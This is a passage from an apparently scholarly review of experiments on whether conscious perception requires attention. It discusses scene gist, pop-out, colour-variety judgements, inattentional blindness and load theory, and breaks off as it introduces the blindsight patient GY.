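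Scores fell by 17 percentage points when people shared attention with the cross, and by another 48 when they were not looking for a scene at all. In Li and colleagues' 2002 experiment, people were always looking for something, because they had to search every photograph for an animal. The letter task drew their spatial attention to the centre but left them free to prepare for a particular kind of object, as in a search for anything red. *Object detection in natural scenes* calls this category-based attention and proposes that efficient detection outside the focus of spatial attention may depend on it. It found that spatial and category-based attention affected detection independently. "Near absence of attention" is therefore too broad a description of the 2002 result, which showed that detection survives when little *spatial* attention is available.

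The 17% figure also has a weakness, because some people may have seen the scene and then forgotten it. They described it only after it had gone, and they had no reason to remember it. Showing the scene twice makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In a dual task, people know before the picture appears that they will have to report it. This makes forgetting less of a problem but gives them a reason to pay the picture some attention, so an experiment can reduce either problem only by making the other worse.

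### Confidence in what people saw

Li and colleagues measured only whether people responded correctly, and people might do so without experience, as in blindsight. Matthews and colleagues (2018), in *Conscious access in the near absence of attention*, addressed this problem by also asking people how confident they were in their answers. They used the ratings to calculate metacognitive accuracy, which is how well confidence tracks correctness. A person who is guessing has no basis for being more confident when she is right. Tsuchiya (2017), in *Consciousness Without Attention and Large Capacity Conscious Memory, Investigated With Metacognition*, describes metacognitive accuracy as a proxy for conscious access.

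The experiment also addressed the complaint about training by adjusting its difficulty to each person's performance, so people needed little practice. They could still tell male from female faces while doing the central task, and their metacognitive accuracy was above chance. With coloured disks, performance fell significantly and metacognitive accuracy dropped to chance. Matthews and colleagues then blended the faces and disks into single images. People could judge the face in the blend but not the arrangement of the colours, so the difference did not come from showing faces and disks in separate displays.

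This is the best reply to the comparison with blindsight. It is stronger for faces than for the contrast between faces and disks, because people who can barely tell two disks apart have few real successes for their confidence to track. Their near-chance metacognitive scores may therefore reflect a poor signal rather than a separate lack of awareness. Confidence, like report, measures access rather than experience itself, but the same limit applies to the evidence from Cohen and colleagues and from Mack and Clarke.

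### Varying the load and the quality of the scene

Most of these studies test whether people can do the scene task at all. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, measured how clearly people reported seeing the scene as the difficulty of the main task varied. A ring of six blue letters appeared for 100 milliseconds on top of a large grey photograph. People reported whether the ring contained an X or an N. The other letters were all Os in the low-load condition and a mixture, such as K, F, S, U and P, in the high-load condition. People then said whether the scene was indoors or outdoors and rated how clearly they had seen it, from 1 ("not at all clearly") through 2 ("brief glimpse") and 3 ("fairly clearly") to 4 ("absolutely clearly").

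In the first experiment the contrast of the photographs varied in eight steps from 3% to 24%. The researchers tested 33 people and analysed 25, leaving out eight whose answers did not fit the curves well. They fitted each person's scene accuracy, and separately the clarity ratings, with the function

f(x) = a + (b − a) / [1 + e^((c − x)/d)]

Here x is the contrast, a and b are the lowest and highest levels of the curve, and c is the threshold, the contrast at which the curve is halfway up. The curve rises more gradually when d is larger, and the middle 80% of the rise spans a contrast range of about 4.4d.

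| First experiment | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Letter accuracy | 87.1% | 74.8% |
| Scene accuracy | 79.4% | 76.9% |
| Contrast threshold for scene accuracy | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| Highest level of the accuracy curve | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Average clarity rating | 2.43 | 2.29 |
| d for the clarity ratings, in points of contrast | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The small fall in scene accuracy, 2.5 points, is an average over pictures of very different quality. At a contrast of 9%, curves drawn with the average parameters give about 77% correct under low load and 66% under high load. At the highest contrasts the curves barely differ, and the small difference in their top levels was not significant. The harder letter task lowered accuracy most when the scene was just becoming visible, as expected if attention strengthens a signal near the limit of what people can use.

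The clarity ratings changed differently. Their threshold did not move, but they rose more gradually as contrast increased under high load. On the fitted curves, the middle 80% of the rise took about 8 points of contrast under low load and 13 under high load. Under high load, people used "brief glimpse" more often and the two clearer ratings less often, but they did not use "not at all clearly" significantly more often.

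The second experiment varied the amount of visual noise in the photographs instead of their contrast. Among the 37 people analysed, scene accuracy fell from 79.7% to 76.6% as load increased, and the clarity ratings again changed more gradually. The accuracy curve for the noisiest pictures levelled off at about 60% under low load and 57% under high load, while load made no difference for the clearest pictures. The paper's abstract reverses the result for the noisiest pictures, but its table and statistical tests show lower accuracy under high load. Kumar and Srinivasan infer that attention helps by filtering out noise. People whose accuracy in heavy noise fell more under high load also tended to show a larger change in how gradually their ratings rose, though the correlation was moderate (−0.39).

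Kumar and Srinivasan take the gradual ratings as evidence against theories on which a content is either conscious or not, but they admit that the test is not decisive. If each scene either reaches awareness or fails to, and the contrast it needs varies from trial to trial, the average rating will still rise smoothly as contrast increases. More variation under high load will make it rise more slowly. The extra "brief glimpse" answers favour a real dimming of experience, but people might choose that rating when they are unsure how to describe what they saw.

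The design limits what the study can show about attention. Every trial included a letter task, so there is no score for the scene task done alone. The ring of letters also lay on top of the photograph, so anyone attending to the ring was attending to places the photograph occupied. The scene results come only from trials with a correct letter answer, but some of those answers were guesses. If people who could not identify the letter guessed at random, about a third of the correct answers under high load were lucky guesses, compared with 15% under low load. Attention may have strayed to the scene on some of those trials, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of load.

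### Why both sides can cite a partial loss

Kumar and Srinivasan think their results weaken the case for gist perception without attention, but grant that they do not prove attention necessary. The results do contradict the strong claim that perceiving gist uses no attention. *Demystifying visual awareness*, a 2020 review, concludes from the wider evidence that every task seems to use some attention. The review suggests treating two tasks as one more complex decision. On that view, people may do worse in a dual task because of how they combine and report information, even if they see just as much. The lower clarity ratings are evidence that the scenes also looked different, at least in Kumar and Srinivasan's first experiment.

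Defenders can reply that a moderate loss doesn't mean people failed to see the scenes. People under high load still classified most scenes correctly and were no more likely to deny seeing them. To show that experience depends on attention, a critic needs evidence that people would stop being aware of the scene if their remaining attention were also removed.

Cohen and colleagues accept part of the defenders' case. *Guidance of visual attention by semantic information in real-world scenes* reports their view that some early processing of a scene may need no attention and may influence people's choices, but that awareness of the gist needs at least a little. This would explain how people could categorise scenes well without consciously experiencing the gist. It fits less easily with the above-chance metacognitive accuracy for faces, unless the central task left enough attention for awareness.

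Load theory offers a different account, in which perception has a limited capacity that a demanding task can exhaust. *Blinded by the load* proposes that the brain is already primed for natural scenes and faces, so they need less activity than other stimuli to reach awareness. A small amount of attention could then be enough for a face but not for a disk. The results would look the same if faces needed no attention and disks needed some.

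If gist needs a little attention, awareness of the scene should keep falling as the main task gets harder until it disappears, whereas if gist needs none, awareness should level off above zero. Cohen and colleagues' finding that impairment grows with difficulty fits the first prediction, but the impairment could still level off at difficulties beyond those tested. Kumar and Srinivasan tested only two levels of load, too few to show whether awareness levels off. A better test would use many levels of difficulty, tell people in advance that scenes will appear, and measure clarity as well as accuracy. Even then, a plateau would count against the need for attention only if the hardest task left none for the scene.

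## Pop-out and colour variety outside the focus of attention

Simple features such as colour and tilt look like better candidates than whole scenes for things people can see without attention. A red dot among green ones, or a tilted line among upright ones, is conspicuous at once, an effect that psychologists call pop-out. They usually measure it with visual search, in which people look for a target among other items and respond as soon as they know whether it is there. The average response time is close to a straight line:

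response time = a + b · n

Search time can be written as a + bn, where n is the number of items, b is the time each item adds, and a is the time taken by everything else, such as pressing the button. When a target pops out, b is close to zero. Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, found that people took the same time to find a circle with a line through it however many plain circles surrounded it. When they had to find a plain circle among circles with lines, each added item slowed them down.

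In 1980, the psychologists Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade offered an explanation, feature integration theory. As *Demystifying visual awareness* summarises the theory, the visual system registers basic features "preattentively", and attention selects items one after another only when a task requires combining features, as in telling a T from an L.

A flat search line shows that adding items doesn't slow the search, but this doesn't mean that finding the target takes no attention. People in a search experiment have nothing else to do, so they can spread their attention over the whole display, which might take no longer for twelve items than for four.

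### An odd tilt during a stream of letters

Joseph, Chun and Nakayama (1997), in *Attentional requirements in a 'preattentive' feature search task*, therefore gave people something else to attend to. Letters appeared at the centre of the screen at 12 a second, and people had to name the one white letter among the black ones. A ring of 12 striped patches also appeared around the letters for 150 milliseconds before masks covered it. On half of the trials, one patch tilted the opposite way from the rest.

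Six people who had never done such an experiment took part. When they ignored the letters, they were 94% correct about whether there was an odd patch. When they also had to name the white letter, and the patches appeared at the same time as that letter, they were 60% correct, where guessing gives 50%. Having to give two answers cannot explain the drop, because accuracy recovered fully when the patches appeared 667 milliseconds after the white letter.

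Joseph and colleagues then asked eight other people to search the same kind of display with varying numbers of patches. Response times did not rise with the number of patches, so the display passed the standard test for pop-out. Two more groups of six people showed a similar loss with arrays of 36 patches.

These people knew about the odd patch and were looking for it, unlike people who miss an unexpected gorilla, so the result is strong evidence that detecting a simple difference can require attention. It is weaker evidence about experience, because people answered only after the letter stream had finished, more than a second after the white letter, and might have seen the odd patch but not stored it. They might also have experienced a ring of striped patches and missed only that one was different.

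### What practice might change

Braun (1998), in *Vision and attention*, replied that the result came from testing novices, and that some aspects of visual experience remain essentially independent of attention in expert observers. Joseph, Chun and Nakayama (1998), in *Reply Vision and attention*, pointed out that Braun had also replicated their original finding, and described two further experiments of his in which the loss shrank with training. They had also found that when the central task was telling an L from a T, as in Braun's earlier work, people's initial loss quickly declined as they learned the tasks.

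The two sides largely agree about the data but disagree about what practice does. Practice might make the letter task easier and free some attention for the patches, in which case the experts' success would not show whether people can see without attention. Or it might change how the visual system handles the patches, so that detecting the odd one requires less attention. *The role of perceptual learning on modality specific* (2007) found that after two to four days of training, a second task no longer impaired performance with coloured stimuli. The improvement carried over to new target positions, and the paper suggests that the change may occur in V4.

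Freed attention may not fully explain why practice helped with the photographs in Li and colleagues' experiment. If practice had only released attention from the letters, it should also have helped with the two-coloured disks, unless the disks needed much more attention.

Braun's results with experts could still refute the claim that consciousness always requires attention, since one exception would be enough. But an expert who shows no measurable loss may still be using a little attention, and the results may not apply to people who haven't trained for hours on striped patches.

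### Colour variety in the rows people ignored

In later experiments, researchers asked people to summarise many items instead of reporting on one odd item. These experiments build on a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of 12 letters. People said they had seen all the letters but could report only three or four. But if a cue picked out one row just after the grid disappeared, they could report nearly all of that row, whichever it was. So detailed information about the whole grid must survive for up to about half a second, in what psychologists call iconic memory. Researchers disagree about whether people experience all those details or hold most of them unconsciously.

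In *We See More Than We Can Report*, Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2014) tested whether people can judge colour variety outside the focus of attention. A white rectangle marked where one row would appear, and then 24 coloured letters appeared in four rows of six for 300 milliseconds. After a 900-millisecond blank, people named a letter from the marked row. In some blocks they then judged whether the colours in the other three rows were varied or similar. Varied colours came from 19 hues around the whole colour wheel, while similar ones usually came from six neighbouring hues.

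In the first experiment, the 12 people analysed were 66% correct about the colour variety of the unmarked rows and 69% correct about the marked row. The second experiment tested whether judging the colours reduced letter memory in nine people. They remembered an estimated 3.08 letters when they also judged the colours and 2.94 when they did not. When the researchers told them to deal with the colours first, colour accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, but letter memory fell to 2.47 letters. People did not seem to alternate between the tasks, since good performance on one did not go with bad performance on the other. A further experiment with six people used masks to rule out colour afterimages.

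Nine people is a small sample from which to conclude that judging colours did not reduce letter performance. They also did the letters-only block before the combined one, so practice with the letters could have hidden a small loss. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* found such a loss in 21 people, who named 47.0% of letters correctly when asked about the colours of the unmarked region and 50.5% when asked about the marked one.

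### Whether judging variety requires seeing the colours

In *Rich conscious perception outside focal attention*, Block uses the 2014 result to argue that people experience more than they can report. He reasons that people cannot judge colour variety without being aware of specific colours, and that the participants' working memory was already full of letters. He concludes that they were conscious of colours that did not fit in the global workspace, a brain-wide network that, on one theory, makes information conscious by broadcasting it to many systems. On his account, only a trace of that experience, the judgement of variety, entered the workspace.

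The argument depends on two further experiments by Bronfman and colleagues. In one, 12 people saw the letters for about 17 milliseconds before a mask and rated how well they had seen the colours. They judged colour variety correctly 47% of the time when they said they had not seen the colours, 68% when they had partly seen them and 84% when they had seen them well. In the other, 13 people could tell whether red or blue letters were in the majority even when they reported seeing no colour. Judging variety thus seems to need some conscious perception of colour, unlike judging which colour is dominant.

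The difference has a simpler explanation. If the colour of each of 18 letters has an independent error of 60 degrees on the colour wheel, the errors largely cancel in the average, leaving an error of about 60/√18, or 14 degrees. They do not cancel in a measure of variety, because they make similar colours look more different. A mask that degrades the colours will therefore make judgements of variety unreliable before judgements of the average, whether or not judgements of variety depend on experience. The letters in the unmarked rows stayed on the screen for 300 milliseconds, and the brain may have represented their colours precisely enough to judge variety without making them conscious.

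The original team also let people press an escape button if they had no impression of the unmarked colours. Nobody pressed it when the letters were coloured. Block reports 93% accuracy on catch trials with colourless letters, but this figure includes only the six of the nine people tested who used the button appropriately.

People may not need to see many colours to judge variety either. Suppose someone sees just two of the 18 unmarked letters, perceives both hues perfectly, and answers "varied" if they are more than five steps apart on the wheel. Similar arrays never contain such a pair, and two letters from a varied array are that far apart 8 times in 19. The person would be right 71% of the time, more often than the people in the experiment were.

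In one version of the experiment, the low-variety colours were six hues scattered around the wheel, so this rule would not work. But someone who saw three letters perfectly, and answered "similar" whenever two of them matched, would still score about 65%. Bronfman, Jacobson and Usher (2019), in *Impoverished or rich consciousness outside attentional focus*, reply to a similar argument by saying that real colour perception is noisy, so people would need more letters than such calculations suggest. They add that experiencing even three unattended colours would support a thin version of their view. That seems fair, but experiencing three colours is much less than experiencing each colour in the array.

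### Changes that people missed

Ward, Bear and Scholl (2016), in *Can you perceive ensembles without perceiving individuals?*, directly tested whether people are aware of the individual colours. According to the Yale Daily News, their three experiments had 12, 24 and 36 participants. The first asked people to choose which of four descriptions best matched their experience, from no colour at all to detailed individual colours. In the other two, the colours of the unmarked letters changed partway through some trials while the variety stayed the same. People still judged variety accurately, but they described their awareness of individual colours as coarse or absent and never noticed during the experiment that every unmarked letter was changing colour. Ward and colleagues conclude that people can be aware of a statistical property without being aware of the features it summarises.

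Bronfman and colleagues object that the change only rearranged the same colours. People might experience a variety of colours without registering which colour is where, and a fleeting experience of the first array might leave nothing to compare with the second. They predict that people would notice if new colours replaced the old ones, such as blue and yellow instead of red and green. *Demystifying visual awareness* describes how people can see closely spaced letters in the wrong order when the letters are away from the centre of gaze, which gives this reply some independent support.

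Missing a change is therefore poor evidence that people saw no individual colours, but it does undermine the inference from an accurate judgement of variety to an experience of each letter's colour. The 2019 paper falls back on a philosophical argument, that it is hard to imagine what seeing variety in colour would be like if nothing looked any particular colour. This is a reason to doubt that people experience variety without experiencing any colours, but it is compatible with their experiencing a few colours in uncertain places.

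### Surprise questions about the same display

People in all these experiments knew the experimenter would ask about colour. Jackson-Nielsen, Cohen and Pitts (2017), in *Perception of ensemble statistics requires attention*, removed that expectation. Students saw nearly the same display, except that the marked row was white, and for 11 trials they reported only letters. On the next trial, the experimenters unexpectedly asked which of three pictures looked most like the array the students had just seen. Only one picture had the right colour variety. Later surprise questions were about the variety or average size of the letters.

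| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Missed colour variety | 78% | 54% | 53% | 67% |
| Missed size property | 58% | 79% | 67% | 60% |
| Letters recalled, letters only | 3.60 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 3.90 |
| Letters recalled, also judging colour | 3.08 | 3.34 | 3.17 | 3.40 |

The miss rates do not measure how many people were blind to the colours, because someone choosing at random would miss 67% of the time. Across the four experiments, about 34% of the 134 people chose the right colour picture, almost exactly the rate for guessing. Many seemed to prefer varied pictures whatever they had seen. In the third experiment, 80% of those who had seen a varied array chose a varied picture, as did 86% of those who had seen a uniform one, though the uniform group had two varied pictures to choose from instead of one.

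Lack of training does not explain the result, because people in the fourth experiment had practised judging colour variety about 15 trials earlier and had scored 97% when it was their only task. Everyone also had to choose a picture, so the result did not depend on people's willingness to say they had seen something, the problem that Nartker and colleagues found with the usual question about inattentional blindness.

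Forgetting is harder to rule out, because the question came 900 milliseconds after the array vanished. Jackson-Nielsen and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Arien Mack's group in which people expected to report coloured circles at the edge of the screen. Half of them didn't notice when the letters that normally appeared in the centre were missing. It would be odd to explain this by saying that they clearly experienced an empty space and then forgot it.

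In the first experiment of a related study, *Ensemble perception requires attention*, 73% of 22 people reported seeing something besides the central target, but only 55% correctly said whether the average size of the background circles had changed, where guessing gives 50%. People may therefore be aware that a group of items is there without being aware of its statistics, such as average size.

### Attention spread over the whole array

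Jackson-Nielsen and colleagues propose that people in the 2014 experiment spread a little attention over the unmarked rows, too little to affect their memory for letters. Their participants, who were not told to treat colour as secondary, were about 82% to 84% correct about colour in the first three experiments but remembered fewer letters. The nine people in the 2014 experiment showed the same trade-off when told to put the colours first. Spread-out attention explains this pattern well, as well as why performance fell to chance when people had no reason to attend to the colours. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble perception without attention depends upon attentional control settings*, likewise found that what people extract from a group of items they are trying to ignore depends on what they are looking for.

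Bronfman and colleagues (2019) accept that some diffuse attention may have reached the unmarked rows. They claim only that people experience some colours outside *focal* attention, which their results support reasonably well. Whether that counts as consciousness without attention depends partly on definitions. Lopez (2022), in *Vicarious attention, degrees of enhancement, and the contents of consciousness*, treats diffuse attention as not selective in any straightforward sense, so experience that depended on it alone could still occur without selective attention. But a person who spreads attention over 24 letters still prioritises them over the rest of the room. The surprise trials came closest to removing that priority, and on those trials people could not identify the colour variety they had been shown.

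## Whether attention can ever be fully withdrawn

People who succeeded in the tasks with a photograph, an odd patch or the colours of unmarked letters always had some chance to attend to these stimuli. Critics of the claim that consciousness can occur without attention argue that the same is true of every such experiment, because nobody has managed to remove attention completely. In a dual task, people expect a question about the second stimulus, so they have a reason to reserve some attention for it. The main task may also not use all their attention. Attention can also move quickly, so someone who settles the main judgement early may attend to the second stimulus before it disappears, or while it is still in iconic memory if no mask follows.

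### Perceptual load theory

The point about spare attention draws on perceptual load theory, which the psychologist Nilli Lavie developed in the 1990s to settle an older dispute. In 1958, Donald Broadbent proposed that attention filters information early, so that people take in only crude features of what they ignore, such as the pitch of a voice. Others held that the brain also identifies ignored things and selects among them afterwards. Lavie proposed that either can happen, depending on the task. In her account, perception has a limited capacity, but people cannot hold any in reserve. Whatever capacity the main task leaves unused goes automatically to other things in view, relevant or not.

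In a typical experiment, people identify a target letter while ignoring another letter off to one side. If the ignored letter calls for the opposite response, they respond more slowly, so they must have processed it. The slowing shrinks or disappears when several similar letters surround the target and make it harder to find. James Macdonald and Lavie later found that a harder letter search also made people less sensitive to a small shape they had been told to look for, an effect they called load-induced blindness.

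Only perceptual demands work this way. Giving people more to remember tends to make the ignored letter more distracting, because they need working memory to stay focused on the task. An exhausting main task can therefore still leave spare perceptual capacity. In the colour-variety experiments, people had to memorise a row of letters. According to load theory, the memory part of that task would have done little to keep attention off the other rows.

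Load theory has no agreed unit of load, so it is easy to defend against contrary results. If a letter that people were told to ignore still distracts them, a supporter can say that the load was too low. Researchers can avoid this only by deciding in advance what counts as high load, for example a certain number of letters around the target.

### How a high score can hide a loss of attention

Even a large loss of attention may barely change people's scores on an easy task. Suppose, for illustration, that the brain takes independent samples of a stimulus in proportion to the attention the stimulus receives. Averaging *n* samples divides the noise by √*n*, so d-prime grows with the square root of attention. The numbers that follow are also illustrative.

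Someone with a d-prime of 3.0 under full attention will be right about 93% of the time in an unbiased yes/no task (Φ(3.0/2)). With half the attention, d-prime falls to 3.0/√2, or 2.1, and accuracy falls to about 86%. With a tenth of the attention, d-prime is 0.95 and accuracy is still about 68%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

Smaller losses of attention would be hard to detect. Taking away a fifth of the attention lowers accuracy from 93% to 91%. If the person did 200 trials in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the drop itself. The drop also shrinks as starting accuracy approaches 100%, so someone who scores 99% would fall only to 95% after losing half the attention. Starting below 93% would not make the losses easier to detect, however. At the 76% that people scored on Li and colleagues' photographs,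 losing half the attention would lower accuracy by about 7 points on this assumption, and losing a fifth would lower it by between 2 and 3.

### Riding past pictures without seeing them

Making the main task more absorbing can reduce leftover attention. In *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness*, people wearing headsets rode through a city on top of a virtual bus for about a minute at a time. They had to track one of three bees flying in front of them. They won two shekels for picking the right bee at the end of each ride and lost two for picking the wrong one. The bees flew faster after each success and slower after each mistake, so the task stayed hard.

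The researchers made the bees fly in front of the bus stops. Each stop displayed a photograph, which was intact at three stops and scrambled at the other seven. After every ride, people rated how clearly they had seen the photograph, from 1 (no experience of it) to 4 (a clear experience), and then tried to pick it out of four pictures.

In the main experiment, 20 people gave the lowest rating on 91.5% of their 40 rides. On those rides they picked the right picture 23.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although they had looked towards each intact photograph for an average of 1.37 seconds. When the researchers replayed ten of the rides and told people to watch the bus stops instead, they reported a clear experience 97.5% of the time. In two earlier samples of 20 people, 74% and 78% of rides received the lowest rating.

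Knowing that a question is coming is therefore not enough to make people see something. But participants had no financial reason to care about the photographs, and their visibility ratings rose slightly as the rides went on, so some attention may have begun to stray. The 95% confidence interval for the picture choices runs from about 20% to 26%, so any hidden sensitivity was likely at most slight. Forgetting is also unlikely to explain the results, because ratings were no lower when more time had passed since the last intact photograph, though participants could still have forgotten within the first few moments.

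The result favours the view that attention is necessary for consciousness, but it does not show what happens when attention is completely absent. The bees flew over the photographs, so people were attending to roughly the right place but not to the right object. They also answered questions only about the photograph, so they may still have had a dim experience of the street going by.

### Splitting attention between two stimuli

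In *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided*, Palmer, Moore and colleagues (2025) made two stimuli equally important instead of trying to draw attention away from one. Two squares of flickering noise appeared for a second, one on each side of the centre of gaze. Each had a 50% chance of containing faint stripes for about a tenth of a second. People judged only one side in some blocks and both sides in others.

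Judging both sides lowered the six observers' accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, which was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 3.2). Their scores were well below ceiling, because the researchers had adjusted the stripes so that people were right about 75% to 85% of the time. Under the square-root assumption, halving attention at 80% correct would have lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points. So either detecting stripes depends less on attention than it does in the illustration, or the two halves of the visual field have partly separate attentional resources, as George Alvarez and Patrick Cavanagh proposed in 2004 for tracking moving objects.

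Rapid switching doesn't explain the result well either. The stripes appeared on both sides at the same moment, so nobody could finish with one side and move to the other. People also didn't seem to alternate between the sides from trial to trial. That would have produced a negative correlation between being right about one side and being right about the other, but the correlation was slightly positive (0.046).

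Dividing attention nevertheless had an effect that the average did not show. When people judged one side, they did 2.3 points better if both sides or neither had stripes than if only one did. When they judged both sides, this gap grew to 6.3 points. The increase was significant only on a one-tailed test, and there were only six observers, but earlier experiments had found the same pattern. A critic can fairly conclude that a second task may have an effect even when the average score stays the same. But a further experiment by Palmer and colleagues suggested that the interference arises in memory or decision, not in perception, so it is poor evidence that people saw the stripes less well.

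### A limit on decisions instead of a supply of attention

If tasks interfere at the stage of decision, the drop in performance when people do two at once may not reflect a shortage of attention. Rosenholtz develops this possibility in *Visual Attention in Crisis*. She thinks that researchers have often mistaken the limits of peripheral vision for limits of attention. Away from the centre of gaze, the visual system summarises features over sizeable regions, which preserves the general layout of a street but jumbles closely spaced letters. Her model of this summary predicts that a disk split into red and green halves will be hard to find among its mirror images. Many of the stimuli that people struggle with in dual tasks are also hard for peripheral vision.

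Peripheral vision cannot explain why people perform worse when they are given a second task but the display and the direction of their gaze stay the same. Rosenholtz proposes that this happens because there is a limit on how complex a decision can be. The brain's response to each picture can be represented as a point in a space with many dimensions. Deciding whether a picture contains an animal then means drawing a boundary between two groups of points. A second two-way judgement creates four groups, which need a more complicated boundary. If the brain can use only boundaries up to a certain complexity, it must simplify those that exceed the limit, and it will then put some pictures in the wrong group.

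A task's complexity is different from its difficulty. When experimenters adjust how long stimuli appear so that tasks are equally hard on their own, some tasks still combine with a central task much better than others. *Demystifying visual awareness* gives the example of judging whether a cube in an unpredictable location is upright or inverted. On Rosenholtz's model, no single region of peripheral vision carries enough information for this, so the brain has to compare several, and people do badly when they also have to do a central task. Recognising a scene may need a simpler boundary. Using a neural network trained to recognise objects, Rosenholtz found that precision too coarse to distinguish arrays of eight coloured squares was enough to identify a street scene fairly closely.

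The proposal also applies to inattentional blindness. People counting passes have not set up a decision about whether a gorilla is present, and a demanding count leaves little complexity for tracking the whole scene.

On this view, all perception results from performing some task, though the person may be unaware of the task and even of its result. Rosenholtz adds that if researchers call this "attention", then all perception requires attention. That would make the critics' claim true largely by definition. A defender could accept it and still hold that people experience scenes without giving them priority over anything else.

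Chapman, Addleman and Störmer (2025), in *In defense of attention*, object that decision boundaries do not account for the effects of attention on perception itself. Rosenholtz grants that the effect of attention on apparent contrast, for example, is harder to explain as a limit on tasks. She also leaves open whether the limit concerns the number of neurons a decision can use, the curvature of its boundary or something else. Until this is settled, researchers cannot use the theory to predict how much two given tasks will interfere. But it gives them a good reason not to treat the drop in performance when people do two tasks at once as a measure of how much attention was withdrawn. *Imagine No Resources*, a 2026 article, supports the same caution by arguing that the effects of load do not require a limited capacity.

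### When attention seems to have nothing to do

Another approach is to look for experiences that should not require attention, rather than trying to withdraw it. Koch and Tsuchiya's example is a single object in an otherwise empty field. If the function of attention is to resolve competition between stimuli, a lone object should not need it, and the recordings from monkeys show that attention changes a neuron's response to a lone stimulus much less than its response to one of two competitors. In *Consciousness and attention*, van Boxtel, Tsuchiya and Koch nevertheless list the isolated object among the more contentious cases. Someone looking at a blank screen will almost certainly attend to the only thing that appears on it. The object also competes with sounds, bodily sensations and the person's own thoughts. The example shows that attention may add little to the experience, but not that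 the experience occurs without it.

Aru and Bachmann (2013), in *Phenomenal awareness can emerge without attention*, list experiences that arise without anyone choosing to attend to them. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex can produce a phosphene, a flash of light with no external source. They claim that a person busy with an unrelated task would see the flash even if the pulse came without warning, and would attend to it only afterwards. They also argue that if tinnitus and hallucinations depended on top-down attention, patients could cure them by ignoring them. Dreams are another example, because ordinary dreamers have little control over what they experience.

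These cases show that people can experience something without *deciding* to attend to it, but they are weaker evidence that attention is absent. The phosphene example is a prediction, not an experimental result, and a sudden flash is the kind of event that draws bottom-up attention. Aru and Bachmann concede that the evidence available to them did not separate consciousness from bottom-up attention. Patients with tinnitus may be unable to ignore the ringing because it keeps attracting their attention. A dreamer who can't choose where to run may still attend closely to whoever is chasing her.

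Aru and Bachmann also consider the reply that the brain first represents a phosphene, top-down attention then amplifies the signal, and the person experiences it only after that. They answer that even if their examples do not rule out this sequence, that would not prove attention is necessary. This is correct, but it does not resolve the dispute.

The philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings finds the usual examples of consciousness without attention, such as scene gist, inconclusive. In 2015 she proposed another, conscious entrainment, in which a person becomes so absorbed in a skilled activity that she no longer guides it herself. A pianist absorbed in a familiar piece might hear and feel the music vividly without directing her mind to any part of it. Jennings understands attention as selection that the person controls, so on her account the pianist is conscious without attending.

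The example depends heavily on that definition. The pianist's brain still prioritises the keys and the sound of the piano over the audience and the temperature of the room. If attention is any prioritised processing, she is attending intently. Many people would also describe her absorption as intense concentration. Conscious entrainment is a plausible case of experience without *directed* attention, but it still involves selection.

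### Making the objection testable

Critics can explain every one of these cases by saying that some attention remained. If they always infer this from the person having seen the stimulus, no result could count against them. Rosenholtz notes that Zivony and Eimer have criticised attention researchers more widely for using a result as evidence that attention occurred and then citing attention as its cause. Defenders of consciousness without attention also cannot use a good score on the main task to infer that no attention was left for the stimulus, since the score shows only that the main task got the attention it needed.

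Aru and Bachmann think defenders of consciousness without attention have less to prove than critics suppose. Michael Cohen and three colleagues had warned in 2012 that a failure to find an effect of attention is a null result and deserves caution. Aru and Bachmann reply that a null result is solid if several experiments with enough statistical power repeat it, and that one well-established exception would refute the claim that attention is always necessary. Both points are right, but repeating a null result shows only that the amount of attention removed made no difference, not how much remained.

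An extension of the earlier illustration shows why this matters. Let *A* be the share of attention that a stimulus receives, and *b* the share of the evidence about it that reaches the observer without attention:

d′ = 3 · √[b + (1 − b) · A]

*b* is 0 if all of the evidence depends on attention, and 0.1 if a tenth of it does not. The table gives accuracy in an unbiased yes/no task.

| Attention received | All evidence needs attention | A tenth needs none |
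|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 93% |
| 50% | 86% | 87% |
| 25% | 77% | 80% |
| 10% | 68% | 74% |
| None | 50% | 68% |

The scores predicted by the two hypotheses differ by only one percentage point when the stimulus gets half the attention, but by 18 when it gets none. A score of 68% could mean that a tenth of the attention remained or that a tenth of the evidence needed no attention. To tell which, researchers need to measure how much attention the stimulus got (*A*) independently of the score.

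Brain rhythms are one candidate for measuring attention. When people attend to one side, alpha waves, which cycle about ten times a second, become weaker over the half of the visual cortex that handles that side. Chapman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jonathan Keefe and Viola Störmer in which this imbalance tracked both voluntary and automatic shifts of attention. Researchers could calibrate the measure for each person by asking them to give a stimulus more or less attention. They could then vary the difficulty of a central task and compare the imbalance with sensitivity and with ratings of how clear the stimulus looked. In the illustration, the square of d-prime rises in a straight line with attention, and the height of the line at zero attention shows whether any evidence gets through without it. The critics would be wrong if clear experiences remained at that point, but their view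 would pass the test if experience faded to nothing as attention did.

The alpha measure compares the two sides of the brain, so it would miss attention spread evenly over the whole screen. Another test could occasionally flash a dot where the picture had been and check whether people responded to it faster than to dots elsewhere. Faster responses would reveal attention to that place without people being asked about the picture, but they would not show attention to a colour or a category wherever it appeared. The researchers would also have to make the stimulus visible or invisible without affecting attention, to check that awareness alone does not change either measure. Even then, the data could only put an upper limit on the attention that remained. A critic who insisted that an amount below that limit was enough for experience would have to say how much is needed, and that figure could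 then be tested.

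## Attention in a patient with blindsight

The first strong evidence for the opposite dissociation, attention without experience, came from a man with blindsight whom researchers call GY.

GY has damage to V1 on one side of his brain and reports no visual experience on his right, though he guesses well on some tasks involving stimuli there. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues, who named blindsight in 1974, defined it as visual capacity "in the absence of acknowledged awareness". Signals probably reach GY's surviving visual areas by routes that bypass V1, such as through the superior colliculus.

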